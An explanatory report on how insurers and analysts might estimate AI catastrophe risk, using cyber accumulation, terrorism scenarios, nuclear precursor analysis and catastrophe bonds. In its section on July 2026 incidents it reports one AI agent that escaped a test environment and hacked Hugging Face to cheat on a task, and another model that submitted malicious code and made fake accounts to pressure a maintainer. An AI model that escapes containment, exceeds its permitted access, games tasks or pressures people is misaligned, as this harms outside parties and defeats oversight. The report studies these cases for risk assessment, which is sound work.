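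The estimates also change when no catastrophe has occurred. In updates before the 2024 study, Cyence deleted some of its most severe events because it doubted they were plausible, while CyberCube increased the number of companies hit in its largest events. Deleting an event sets its probability to zero, as the Japanese mapmakers in effect did with magnitude 9 earthquakes off Tohoku. Cyence may have been right, but there has not yet been a large cyber catastrophe against which to check either change.

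### NotPetya, 2017

On June 27, 2017, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, destructive malware disguised as ransomware, through a tax program that the Ukrainian government required firms to use. *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021), a post on the New York Federal Reserve's blog Liberty Street Economics, describes how the malware spread from Ukrainian subsidiaries to global companies, including the shipping firm Maersk and the drug maker Merck. It did about $10 billion of damage. An insurer that mapped only its customers' main suppliers would have missed the danger, because the shared weakness was tax software used by their Ukrainian subsidiaries.

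The losses then spread to firms that the malware had not infected. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2023), in *Pirates without borders*, found that losses among the infected companies' customers amplified the initial drop in profits fourfold. Customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more. As with the Thai floods, an insurer needed to know who supplied the firms it insured, and also how easily each firm could replace those suppliers.

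Verisk's *Could NotPetya's Tail Be Growing?* reports that NotPetya had cost insurers more than $3 billion by 2019, about 85% of it on property policies that were not written with cyberattacks in mind. An insurer that had added up only its cyber policies would have missed most of its exposure. Two companies' claims made up over 80% of the insured loss, so insurers faced mainly two very large losses rather than an accumulation of many. WannaCry, another malware outbreak in 2017, did about $4 billion of damage but cost insurers only $50–60 million. Even an exact count of infected firms would not have been enough to predict insurers' losses in the two outbreaks.

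### The CrowdStrike outage, 2024

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed more than 8 million Windows computers. Airlines canceled or delayed over 7,000 flights. Guy Carpenter's *A Closer Look* (2024) reports that CrowdStrike's customers included nearly 60% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, but estimates that the outage affected under 1% of firms with cyber insurance worldwide. An insurer of large companies could therefore have had a far larger share of its customers affected than the worldwide average.

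Some cyber models covered only malicious attacks, and the others had no event that matched the accidental CrowdStrike outage. Guy Carpenter had to adapt the closest simulated events, using the market shares of CrowdStrike and Windows to estimate how many firms were affected. It estimated insured losses of $300 million to $1 billion, and CyberCube estimated $400 million to $1.5 billion. Cyence's estimate of $1–3 billion in economic losses looks low, because the analytics firm Parametrix estimated $5.4 billion in direct losses for Fortune 500 companies alone, with insurance covering 10–20% of that, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*.

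Fast recovery kept the insured loss down, because cyber policies usually pay for lost income only after a waiting period of 4 to 12 hours. Guy Carpenter writes that 90% of the computers were working again after 12 hours, but CyberCube cites a security company's figure of 19 hours. The difference matters because, if the 12-hour figure is right, most failures ended within the longest waiting periods.

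The outage also exposed two errors in thinking about accumulation. Most modelers had treated failures in the cloud and on a company's own machines as separate events, although cloud systems and company machines often both run Windows. And underwriters would have rated many of the affected firms as good risks because they installed security updates automatically. CyberCube concludes that a practice that protects a firm from ordinary attacks can expose it to a shared failure. An insurer that rewards every customer for the same good practice may therefore be increasing its accumulation.

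At the time, CyberCube estimated that a loss of this size would occur once every two to six years, but also said that it could be the largest in 20 years of dedicated cyber insurance. At those rates, 20 years should have brought between three and ten such losses. The model could still be right, because the market used to be much smaller. If the market grew at the 23% a year that Guy Carpenter found among its clients, it was about an eighth as large in 2014 as in 2024. A fair test would estimate what older attacks would cost today's policyholders, as Friedman did with old earthquakes.

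The record provides even less evidence about larger losses. Using a curve based on CyberCube's model, Howden Re's *Cygenesis* (2026) estimates that cyber catastrophes will cost about 40% of premiums in one year out of every 10–18, roughly. No year has come close, but at those rates there would be a 35–56% chance of going ten years without such a loss.

The loss from a known outage is also hard to estimate. In October 2025, two automated systems at Amazon's cloud business tried to update the same data at the same moment, causing an outage that affected over 70,000 organizations. CyberCube estimated the insured loss at $38–581 million, according to Actuarial Review, so the upper end was 15 times the lower end. In the widest of the first estimates for Hurricane Katrina, the upper end was 2.5 times the lower end.

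### What AI systems have in common

Trout and colleagues cite estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models for over 80% of AI deployments, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide about 60% of the cloud computing that AI agents run on. These are combined shares, so a failure at one company would affect a smaller share. But the largest of the three model providers must supply at least 27% of deployments, and Google is on both lists.

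AI could cause simultaneous losses in several ways, and each requires different data. The classification and examples in the table below come from Trout and colleagues, and the last column follows from those examples and that classification.

| Source of accumulation | Example | What an insurer would need to map |
|---|---|---|
| Single point of failure | A flaw at one model provider, cloud firm or maker of business software | Which firms depend on that company, and for what |
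| Correlated trigger | A prompt that defeats the safeguards of every provider's models, or a court ruling that widens liability for AI | Which firms have the same weakness, whoever their supplier is |
| Interactions among agents | Agents that react to one another, like the trading programs behind a flash crash | Which agents deal with each other, and how heavily |

Most developers of AI applications keep a backup model from a second provider. This helps if the main provider goes down, unless both providers use the same cloud or the second can't handle the sudden demand. A backup does nothing about a weakness that all models share, and little about a flaw nobody has noticed. In 2025, OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable and reversed the change a week later because many users found that it flattered them and could reinforce delusions. The model kept running during that week, so the problem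 would not have triggered a switch to a backup.

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with the public terms of 26 insurance products and exclusions. They concluded that concentration among model providers is the clearest new limit on what insurers can cover, because it breaks the assumption that customers' losses are independent. This limit is less new for outages than they suggest, since firms already depend on a few cloud companies and on Windows. A hidden flaw in a shared model is a newer risk. The model could give thousands of firms the same bad advice for months, with no crash to show when the event began.

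Interactions among agents are the hardest to map, because a joint failure could occur even if every company ran its own agents safely. Trout and colleagues give a small example from 2023. Users got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to play an evil character and posted the results online. Bing then found those posts when it searched the web, which made the character easier to bring out again. Trout and colleagues guess that no more than fifty people in the world study such failures full time.

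### What nobody measures

Trout and colleagues list figures that nobody systematically tracks, including the share of AI agents that rely on the same model providers, clouds, tools and data sources, and the volume of traffic between agents. Their own figure of over 80% for the share that relies on the same three model providers should therefore count as a rough market estimate.

The biggest gap in the data is what firms use the models for. An advertising agency and a hospital might spend the same amount with the same provider, but if the service fails, the agency can write its own copy for a day, while the hospital may be unable to admit patients. Suppose 270 of the 1,000 firms in the portfolio use the largest provider. For that same market share, an outage stops about 14 firms if 5% of the provider's customers have built the model into essential operations and have no working backup, and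 135 if half have.

Insurers mostly regard AI as worsening existing cyber losses rather than as a separate risk, according to Artemis' *AI treated as force-multiplier for cyber losses. Introduces aggregation, correlation risks*, which reports on work by CyberCube. CyberCube reasonably says that the need to model failures in the AI supply chain depends on how much critical operations come to rely on AI. But an insurer can't tell when that reliance is high enough to require modeling unless it asks customers which operations would stop if their AI model stopped working. For now, insurers mainly limit their exposure through exclusions and low policy limits.

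### Which harms the data can inform

Exposure data is most useful for outages and for flaws in widely used models, because the harm falls mainly on the provider's customers and the people they serve. A list of customers and uses would allow a reasonable estimate of how large one event could be, in deaths as well as dollars. For example, an analyst who knew which hospitals use a given model to check drug doses, and how many patients each has, could estimate whether a flaw might kill more than 50 people before anyone noticed. The analyst would still need another source for the rate of such flaws.

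The potential victims of AI-assisted cyberattacks are the firms that run the vulnerable software, whether or not they use AI, so a list of AI customers would not identify them. Trout and colleagues point out that a new AI model can change everyone's risk even if the model itself has no flaw. They cite Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic unveiled in April 2026 and which can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Cyber modelers already try to map which firms run which software, so their data would be useful here too.

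The same data is almost useless for modeling a pandemic that someone starts with help from AI. One attacker needs only one capable model, which could have a tiny share of the market, and the whole population is exposed. Epidemiologists' data on travel, immunity and hospital beds would be far more useful for estimating the deaths.

Loss of control over AI is a partial exception. If a dangerous tendency appeared in one widely used model, a count of its running copies, with the systems each could reach, would help show how many agents might act on the tendency at once. Records of who can shut them down would also matter. But the people harmed might have no connection to the provider, and the agents could gain access to systems that the analyst had not mapped.

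## Written scenarios and near misses

An insurer with no credible rate for a disaster can still describe one in detail and estimate what it would cost. The US Treasury and Lloyd's of London both ask insurers to do this every year. For AI disasters, some researchers want underwriters to assign probabilities to these scenarios as well. Analysts can also estimate a rate from near misses by asking how likely a real event was to end much worse.

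### A car bomb in Atlanta

The GAO, Congress's auditor, reports that American insurers generally stopped covering terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001. They lacked the data to model or price it reliably, according to a report by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). In 2002 Congress created a program under which the government shares the cost of large terrorism losses. To find out what an attack might cost, the Treasury now writes a scenario describing a hypothetical attack each year and sends it to insurers as part of a compulsory request for data.

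*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) quotes the scenario from the 2024 data call, in which the Treasury asks insurers to estimate the cost of an attack but not its probability. In the scenario, a car bomb explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on Tuesday, September 19, 2023, and the wind carries radioactive cesium about 10 kilometers to the northeast. The text specifies the size of the bomb, the wind and the neighborhoods affected, so every insurer estimates the cost of the same event. Each insurer adds up its own policies in the area for property damage, lost business income and injured workers.

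The totals below are sums of the results for each type of insurer in the Federal Insurance Office's 2024 and 2026 reports, both titled *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program*.

| Data call | Place | Insured loss | Part the government would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Las Vegas | $4.3 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 2024 | Atlanta | $10.1 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 2025 | Newark | $1.5 billion | $0.3 billion |
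| 2026 | Ashburn, Virginia | $14.6 billion | $4.8 billion |

These figures leave out small insurers, which don't have to answer, and liability claims, which made up about 12% of insured losses from the September 11 attacks.

Under the program, an insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums on the kinds of policy covered, and the government then pays 80% of the rest. In the Atlanta scenario, the larger ordinary insurers would lose $3.6 billion and get nothing from the government, because none would exceed its deductible. Captive insurers, which companies set up to insure themselves, would lose $5.8 billion and get back $4.4 billion. The Treasury would later recover 140% of its payments through a surcharge on all commercial policyholders.

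The scenario in the U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) is closer to a failure of AI infrastructure. Terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo jet over a cluster of data centers in Ashburn and use malware to shut down a major cloud provider across the country. A quarter of the provider's services return after 18 hours and the last quarter after a week, with an average outage of about three days. Of the $14.6 billion in losses, $12.9 billion falls under cyber insurance policies.

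That $12.9 billion is probably too high for a single event, because the instructions require each insurer to pick the cloud provider whose outage would cost it the most. If some insurers picked Amazon and others Microsoft, the total includes outages at both. The Treasury therefore can't tell from the total what an outage at any one provider would cost the market.

### What a loss without a probability is good for

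Lloyd's uses scenario losses to limit how much risk its members take on. *Realistic Disaster Scenarios* lists 11 compulsory scenarios, including a Florida windstorm, a Japanese earthquake, terrorism and cyber risks. Each syndicate (a group of investors that insures as a unit) must also define two more events that these scenarios don't cover. This requirement is useful for a new risk like AI, because the people who write the policies may notice a danger before Lloyd's central staff do.

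Lloyd's limits how much a syndicate may lose in each scenario, except the two that syndicates define themselves. Before reinsurance, the loss may not exceed 80% of the sum of the syndicate's required capital and planned profit. After reinsurance, it may not exceed 30%. If that sum is $500 million, the limits are $400 million and $150 million. A syndicate that exceeds either limit has to write fewer policies or, for the second limit, buy more reinsurance. It can do either without knowing how likely the scenario is.

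Choosing a scenario still requires a judgement of probability. Lloyd's asks for "a realistic forecast of maximum anticipated losses", not an absolute maximum, and deciding what is realistic requires some idea of what is likely. The choice also determines which risks the limits control. A syndicate could pass every test and still fail because of an event outside the scenarios, as insurers with no scenario for Thai floods found in 2011.

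Estimating the loss from a scenario can also replace an unanswerable question, how often the event happens, with an easier one, whether it happens more often than some threshold. Suppose a backup system costs $10 million a year and would cut the loss from a cloud failure from $10 billion to $5 billion. It pays for itself if the failure happens more than once every 500 years on average. A company that can't estimate the true rate may still be confident that it is higher than that.

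Calculating an average annual loss or an exceedance curve requires the rate of each scenario as well as its loss. The Ashburn attack would cost ten times as much as the Newark attack, but it would add less to the average annual loss if it were twenty times less likely. Some modelers think they can estimate these rates. RMS argues that terrorism can be modeled as a "control process", in which outside constraints limit what terrorists can do, and has built a catalog of simulated attacks on that basis.

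Trout and colleagues want the Treasury's terrorism program, the British insurance regulator and Lloyd's to commission AI catastrophe scenarios. The Ashburn text would need few changes to become one. It could name an AI provider instead of a cloud provider and replace the outage with a month of subtly wrong answers. Each insurer would then have to identify which of its customers would act on those answers. Many insurers couldn't do this yet, because they don't know what their customers use AI for, but they would learn from trying which data to collect.

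### *Dark Speculation*: from stories to probabilities

Carpenter and colleagues propose turning such stories into probability estimates. They sort catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. An estimate based only on past catastrophes leaves out the second and third groups. Writing stories moves events from the third group to the second, where people can estimate their probability and cost.

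An agency, which could be a government body, an insurer or a nonprofit, writes a detailed story of a disaster. A separate group of underwriters then estimates the probability of the event over a stated period and the loss if it occurs. The agency adds these figures to the estimates for disasters that have already happened, publishes the story and the new total, then starts another. The work is split because someone who has spent weeks making a disaster sound plausible may come to believe in it, while an underwriter who sees only the finished text can judge it with more detachment.

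The paper represents the accumulated result of each kind of risk as a jump process, a quantity that usually changes gradually but sometimes drops suddenly:

X(t) = αt + σw(t) − (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N)

Here αt is a steady trend, σw(t) is ordinary random variation, each Z is the loss from one catastrophe, and N is the number of catastrophes up to time t. The storytelling process covers only the catastrophes. If they arrive at an average rate of λ a year and cause an average loss of ξ, the expected loss is λξ a year. This estimate is an ordinary average annual loss, except that some rows of the event table come from stories.

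To measure the benefit, Carpenter and colleagues consider an analyst who uses the historical record and notices each imagined risk only with probability π. That analyst's estimate is too low by (1 − π)λξ on average. Suppose disasters of known kinds cost an average of $2 billion a year, and the underwriters judge that an imagined $200 billion disaster happens once a century, which adds another $2 billion a year. If π is 20%, the analyst's estimate averages $2.4 billion a year, which is $1.6 billion less than the $4 billion estimate that includes the story.

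But this is the analyst's error only if the underwriters are right. The paper measures bias against their estimate instead of the true risk, so including stories comes out better by definition. If the disaster actually happens once in 1,000 years, the true average loss is $2.2 billion. The analyst is then wrong by $0.2 billion and the underwriters by $1.8 billion. In this example, the story improves the total only if the true loss from the imagined event is above $1.2 billion a year, that is, if the underwriters overestimated it by less than about 67%. Expert estimates of extreme AI risks are much less reliable than that. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the specialists' median for extinction was more than seven times the superforecasters'. Risks that nobody has imagined could offset an overestimate, but a forecaster can't count on that.

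Carpenter and colleagues do consider errors by the underwriters. In one extension, the underwriters misjudge losses, but their errors average zero, so the estimate becomes less precise but not biased. In another, the writers produce an alarming story about a global disaster, and the underwriters correct it by giving it a very low probability. To get this result, the paper assumes that the underwriters estimate a disaster's frequency more accurately the larger the disaster is. If anything, the evidence from elicitation suggests the opposite. SaferAI's simulated experts did worst on very large losses, and nobody has enough resolved questions about 1-in-1,000 events to know how well human experts judge them.

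The Atlanta data call, the paper's main precedent, is also weaker support than it appears, because the Treasury asked only for the loss from an attack. Underwriters routinely estimate such losses from lists of insured buildings and workers. The exercise therefore provides no evidence that they can also judge how often such attacks occur.

A detailed story makes the probability harder to estimate, because the chance of a radioactive bomb at one particular corner at one particular hour is practically zero. An underwriter has to decide which broader class of events the story represents, such as any radioactive bomb in an American city. Two underwriters who agree about the danger could set very different rates if they choose different classes. The paper is also inconsistent about how to combine several stories of the same kind. One formula adds their expected losses and another averages them,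 so with ten stories the results differ by a factor of ten. Adding counts the same attack ten times if the stories are all versions of it, while averaging leaves out nine-tenths of the expected loss if they are separate dangers.

An organizer could add calibration questions, which are scenarios about events that somebody already counts, such as break-ins at hospitals. The answers would at least show which underwriters are bad at estimating rates from written scenarios.

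The stories may be more valuable for planning prevention, which doesn't require a probability. In the paper's AI example, a terrorist uses an AI model to help make a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway, where 5,000 people ride in the contaminated cars. The story includes no death toll or probability, but it does show where others could intervene: the AI company could flag the request, security agencies could check laboratories, and the subway could warn passengers. An insurer or government could ask what each intervention would cost and whether it would also stop other attacks.

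### CyberCube's six event families

In *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a September 2026 report from the modeling firm CyberCube, Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum sort AI losses into six families of events. The families are meant to help insurers work out which policies they might have to pay out on.

| Family | What goes wrong | One of the report's examples | Amount given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media, regulatory and protected information | The design of the AI creates legal liability | Authors' lawsuit against Anthropic over pirated books | $1.5 billion |
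| Output generation failure | The AI gives a person bad information | Invented citations in a Deloitte report for the Australian government | partial refund of a fee of about A$440,000 |
| Automated decision failure | The AI makes a bad decision itself | Air Canada's chatbot offers a refund that doesn't exist | none |
| AI physical perils | A bad decision or malicious use causes physical harm | Fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot | $243 million |
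| Adversarial exploitation | Attackers use AI or trick it | Fake video call at the engineering firm Arup | about $25.6 million |
| Supply chain and dependency failure | Part of the AI supply chain fails or is withdrawn | Forced withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 | none |

The report gives no frequency or modeled loss for any of the families, although its subtitle calls it a framework for quantifying risk. Its dollar figures all come from single past cases. The $1.5 billion settlement is large enough for insurers to call it catastrophic, but no example comes close to the $50 billion that Trout and colleagues call societal-scale. A modeler could use a list like this as the first draft of an event set, but would still have to add the events, rates and losses.

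A modeler would also have to split the families first. The physical perils family includes both a factory robot that fell on a worker and the design of biological agents. A robot accident usually kills one person, and an engineered pandemic could kill millions, so a single rate for the family would mostly reflect robot accidents and would be no use for estimating the risk of a pandemic. The supply chain family is closer to what a modeler needs, because its events can affect every user of an AI model at once.

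### How close a reactor came to melting

Nuclear regulators have a method for getting more information from near misses. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and after about 20 minutes the operators found the open valve and shut it off. A record of meltdowns would not have included this event, but eighteen months later the same sequence melted much of the core at Three Mile Island.

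Precursor analysis gives an event at a nuclear plant a partial score, equal to the probability that it would have led to core damage. In the plant's event trees and fault trees, the analyst marks everything that failed as failed and gives everything that worked its usual probability of failure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts an event as a precursor if the probability of core damage is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

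In the hypothetical reactor from the discussion of fault trees, each of two pumps fails 1 time in 20, the power fails 1 time in 200, and cooling is lost if both pumps fail or the power does. If a pipe breaks and only one pump fails, the core survives. But the other pump or the power might have failed too, so the score is about 0.055, more than seven times the ordinary risk of a meltdown after a pipe break, 0.0075. The method also covers faults found when no pipe has broken. If inspectors find that one pump was out of order for a month, and pipes break once in 1,000 years, the fault raised the chance of a meltdown by about four in a million, enough to count as a precursor.

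Adding up the scores and dividing by reactor-years of operation gives a rough meltdown rate. *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982) did this for American plants from 1969 to 1979 and estimated one severe accident every 220 to 590 reactor-years. The Reactor Safety Study had estimated one every 20,000. American reactors have since run for about 4,500 more reactor-years without another meltdown, while even the lower precursor rate implied seven or eight. Safety improvements after Three Mile Island explain some of the gap, but the precursor estimate was probably also too high.

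One reason is that the scoring takes observed failures as given but still assigns equipment that worked its usual chance of failing. In the hypothetical reactor, a pipe break with no other failures scores 0.0075, one with a single failed pump scores 0.055, and a meltdown scores 1. Over many pipe breaks, the score averages about 0.019, or 2.6 times the true probability of a meltdown after a break. Precursor scores are therefore better for ranking near misses, and for seeing whether they are becoming more serious, than for estimating the rate of catastrophes.

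### Making history turn out worse

Most industries don't have a fault tree for every plant. Gordon Woo, a catastrophe modeler at RMS, proposed a looser method in *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events* (2019). A downward counterfactual is an imagined version of a past event with a worse outcome. The analyst starts with what happened, changes one detail, and looks for further changes that would increase the loss. After a bad event, people more often imagine how they could have avoided it, so they rarely look for the worse versions.

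In December 1994, hijackers seized an Air France jet in Algiers, and French commandos stormed it after it landed in Marseille. Investigators believed that the hijackers meant to destroy the plane over Paris. If an insurer had asked in 1995 how the hijacking could have ended worse, it might have added a jet hitting a tall building to its scenarios six years before September 11.

The method is good for finding missing events, but it has no natural stopping point, because any event can become a catastrophe with enough changes. An analyst can limit this by giving each change a probability and multiplying the probabilities, which turns the counterfactual into a kind of precursor analysis. In a reactor, the probabilities come from tests of the pumps, but for the hijacking, the analyst would have to guess how likely the commandos were to fail.

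### Two incidents from July 2026

In July 2026, an AI agent broke out of a test at OpenAI. According to Laux and colleagues, it used previously unknown software flaws to get out of its offline environment and then reached a machine with internet access. They say it hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal information that would help it cheat on a problem it had been set.

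In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

Worse versions of both are easy to write. Many companies download models from Hugging Face, so an intruder that altered a popular model could have affected thousands of them. Fake accounts had already helped a human attacker who spent about two years winning the trust of a maintainer of xz Utils, a compression tool used in many Linux systems, and got a back door into it in 2024. An engineer noticed the back door by chance before it had spread widely, but a similar one might go unnoticed.

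Some of these versions change more of the original incident than others. In the software case, the analyst only has to assume that the defenses failed, because the model had already submitted harmful code. The agent that broke into Hugging Face was looking for test answers, so a version in which it sabotages models also changes its aim. An analyst can't estimate the probability of that change from a diagram of the company's network. In a stricter counterfactual, the agent would keep its aim and do damage by accident, for example by disabling a service that other companies rely on.

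To calculate a conditional probability of catastrophe, an analyst would first need a threshold, such as more than $1 billion in damage, and then evidence for each step between the incident and that outcome.

| Step | Data that would help |
|---|---|
| The model attacks | The share of repeated runs in which it does so |
| The target's defenses fail | Trials against copies of the target, with its usual staff and checks |
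| Nobody notices in time | Detection times from similar attacks by people |
| The attack reaches essential systems | A list of the firms and public services that use the software |
| The damage passes the threshold | What those systems do, and how long they take to restore |

The first step is the easiest to measure, and AI researchers have an advantage here over nuclear engineers, who can't rerun an accident. The UK institute reran its scenario and found that the model attacked no less often when the prompt described the target as a real, unrelated person. This counts against the explanation that the model attacked only because it treated the target as fictional. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their outputs also more often included statements that they were being tested, so their lower rate may not carry over to real use.

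The later steps depend on people and organizations outside the test. Suppose, for illustration, that a maintainer accepts the malicious code 5% of the time. Once accepted, the code has a 20% chance of going unnoticed until release. If released, it has a 10% chance of reaching essential systems, and if it reaches them, a 10% chance of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The probability of catastrophe given the incident is then 1 in 10,000. If each of the four figures could be three times higher or lower, the probability ranges from about 1 in 120 to 1 in 810,000. Without data on those steps, an analyst can't tell whether the incident was a serious near miss or an alarming failure with little chance of large-scale harm.

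A yearly rate would also require a count of incidents. If each incident had a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, 20 incidents a year would lead to one catastrophe about every 500 years on average. American nuclear plants must report specified kinds of events to the regulator, which also knows how many hours each reactor ran. AI companies choose what to disclose about many of their internal tests. Laux and colleagues note that Anthropic has admitted to incidents similar to the Hugging Face breach, but nobody outside the companies knows how many others there were or how many test runs they came from.

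Trout and colleagues propose a voluntary, anonymous database modeled on NASA's for aviation. Pilots report mistakes to NASA that they might otherwise hide, so a similar system for AI could reveal new ways for safeguards to fail. But voluntary reports can't give a rate, because nobody knows what share of incidents they cover. A rate would require developers to report every escape from a test environment and every unauthorized attack on an outside system, along with the number of runs and the safeguards in place. The safeguards matter because a rate from tests run with them off would apply to other tests with the same settings, but only loosely to a model that the public uses with its safeguards on. The UK AISI test, for example, ran with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October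 2026).

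## Insurance and catastrophe bond prices as evidence

Sellers of cover against a rare disaster have to set a price even if the disaster has never happened. The price depends partly on how likely the seller thinks the disaster is, so an analyst can work backwards from it to a probability. This is attractive for AI because people lose money when they misjudge a price, which is usually not true when they misjudge a survey question. But the method is hard to apply to severe AI harm because there is hardly any market for covering it.

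### From a spread to a probability

A catastrophe bond passes an insurer's risk to investors. They put, say, $100 million into a trust, which holds it in safe assets. Each year they receive the interest on those assets plus a spread that the insurer pays. If a specified disaster strikes before the bond matures, typically after three years, the insurer takes some or all of the $100 million. Otherwise the investors get it back.

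The spread is the expected loss plus a charge for bearing risk. If the charge is k times the expected loss, then:

expected loss = spread / (1 + k)

With a 6% spread and a charge equal to twice the expected loss, the expected loss is 2% a year. If the disaster always wipes out the whole investment, that means a 2% chance each year. But nobody can observe the charge directly, and the answer changes with it:

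| Charge, as a multiple of expected loss | Expected loss implied by a 6% spread | Return period, if every payout takes the whole investment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% | 25 years |
| 1 | 3% | 33 years |
| 2 | 2% | 50 years |
| 5 | 1% | 100 years |

If a typical payout takes only half the investment, the probability in each row doubles.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), a proposal for AI catastrophe bonds, says investors have charged roughly 2–5 times the expected loss, on top of the expected loss itself, with the higher multiples for new or poorly modeled risks. On that basis, a 6% spread implies an expected loss of 1–2%. But traders usually quote the multiple as the whole spread divided by the expected loss. If the past figures follow that convention, the added charge was only 1–4 times the expected loss, and a 6% spread implies an expected loss of 1.2–3%.

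The charge would be harder to estimate for an AI bond. Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes rarely coincide with a fall in the stock market. A disaster bad enough to trigger an AI bond would probably also lower the share prices of AI companies, so investors would want a higher return for the risk of losing money on both at once. An analyst who applied the usual hurricane charge to an AI bond would therefore overestimate the probability of a disaster.

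Prices are also less independent of catastrophe models than they look. A modeling firm normally calculates a natural catastrophe bond's expected loss and chance of a payout, and investors start from those figures. The price of a Florida hurricane bond is therefore largely based on a model's estimate, with a markup added.

### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

In July 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of bonds to help poor countries respond to epidemics. The safer class of $225 million paid a spread of 6.5%, and the riskier class of $95 million paid 11.1%. AIR modeled the risk. If the riskier class's spread covered the expected loss plus a charge of one to two times that loss, the expected loss was 3.7–5.6% a year.

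For a coronavirus, the riskier class of bonds could pay out only after the outbreak had lasted 12 weeks and killed at least 250 people, including at least 20 in a second country, and only if cases were still increasing. COVID-19 met these conditions in April 2020. Investors in the riskier class lost their entire investment, and those in the safer class lost a sixth of theirs. Together with related derivatives, the bonds provided about $196 million for 64 countries.

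That loss doesn't show that the price was too low. If the implied expected loss came entirely from total losses, the implied chance of one within three years was about 11–16%.

The trigger also limits what anyone can infer from the price. From 2018 to 2020, an Ebola epidemic killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but the bonds paid nothing because the disease did not kill 20 people in any other country. The bonds did pay out for COVID-19, but payouts for a coronavirus were capped. Trout and colleagues estimate that the pandemic caused over $10 trillion in direct health-related losses in the United States alone, about 50,000 times what the bonds and derivatives paid. An investor who expected a pandemic just large enough to reach the cap would have accepted the same price as one who expected millions of deaths.

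### Were the first nuclear rates accurate?

Nuclear power is the favorite precedent for insuring AI because insurers began covering reactors in the 1950s with almost no record of accidents. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, calls the arrangement successful and notes that insurers studied the causes of accidents because they had too few losses to analyze. The evidence is poor for the stronger claim that the early rates were accurate.

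McClure's *A Review of Nuclear Energy Insurance* describes how nuclear insurers set property rates in their first eleven years. An engineer inspected the plant, and a rating bureau started with the ordinary fire rate and added amounts for machinery breakdown, miscellaneous risks and the nuclear hazard. To calculate the nuclear amount, the bureau assigned the reactor "value units" for its type, use, power and containment, then multiplied them by a base rate. For a typical power reactor insured for $53 million, the nuclear amount was 28.9 cents per $100 of cover, or about $153,000 a year.

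If all of that money had gone toward total losses, it would have paid for one per reactor every 346 years. The insurers must have expected total losses to be rarer than that, because the money also had to cover smaller accidents, expenses and profit. It is impossible to tell from the rate how much rarer.

After eleven years, losses and expenses had used up about 55% of the property premiums. The largest nuclear loss, at the Fermi reactor in Michigan, cost nearly $2 million. McClure writes that with thousands of ordinary policies, such a result would call for lower rates. But the insurers had few policies, some of them huge, and one meltdown could cost many millions. He was right to be cautious, but for the same reason, the 55% figure can't show that the rates were accurate. The other 45% could have been a sensible reserve for a meltdown or an overcharge.

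To partly make up for not knowing the right rate, the liability insurers held back some of each premium and later returned what they had not needed for claims. American Nuclear Insurers' *About Us*, a company timeline, lists the first such refund before the Three Mile Island accident. That suggests early losses were lower than the insurers had allowed for, although a decade with few claims would have led to a refund even if the rate was too low.

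Current rates still look high compared with the loss record. The average annual premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator. The American Nuclear Society puts the required cover at $500 million, so the premium is 0.22% of the cover, enough to pay the full amount once every 455 years. In about 5,000 reactor-years, American reactors have had one major accident, Three Mile Island. It cost the liability insurers about $71 million, which is less than the required cover even after adjusting for inflation.

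Trout's explanation for the gap is that insurers charge extra for uncertainty, probably to avoid the winner's curse. If ten insurers make honest but imprecise estimates of a new risk, the one with the lowest estimate will offer the cheapest policy, win the business and probably lose money, so each adds a margin. The nuclear record is therefore evidence that the rates were high enough to keep the insurers in business, but whether they matched the true risk is unknown.

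### What insurers charge for AI risk

Most AI risk has no separate price. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was "silent", meaning it came from policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. A company's ordinary liability premium includes some amount for AI errors, but neither the insurer nor the company has worked out how much.

Insurers are starting to remove this cover. Leung and colleagues describe standard wording from Verisk that excludes generative AI from general liability policies, and a separate exclusion filed by the insurer W. R. Berkley. A smaller group of insurers sells cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured companies against gradual declines in a model's accuracy since 2018, and Armilla launched a liability product backed by Lloyd's in 2025. The limits on such policies are usually tens of millions of dollars.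 The policies' prices could eventually help to estimate how often a business chatbot makes an expensive mistake, but their limits are far below California's threshold for catastrophe, which is $1 billion in property damage.

An insurance exclusion is weak evidence that a disaster is likely. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has argued that insurers could absorb a very large AI loss at one company, but can't readily price a mistake by one AI provider that hits many customers at once. An insurer worried about many simultaneous losses might refuse to cover an event even if it thought the chance was one in a thousand.

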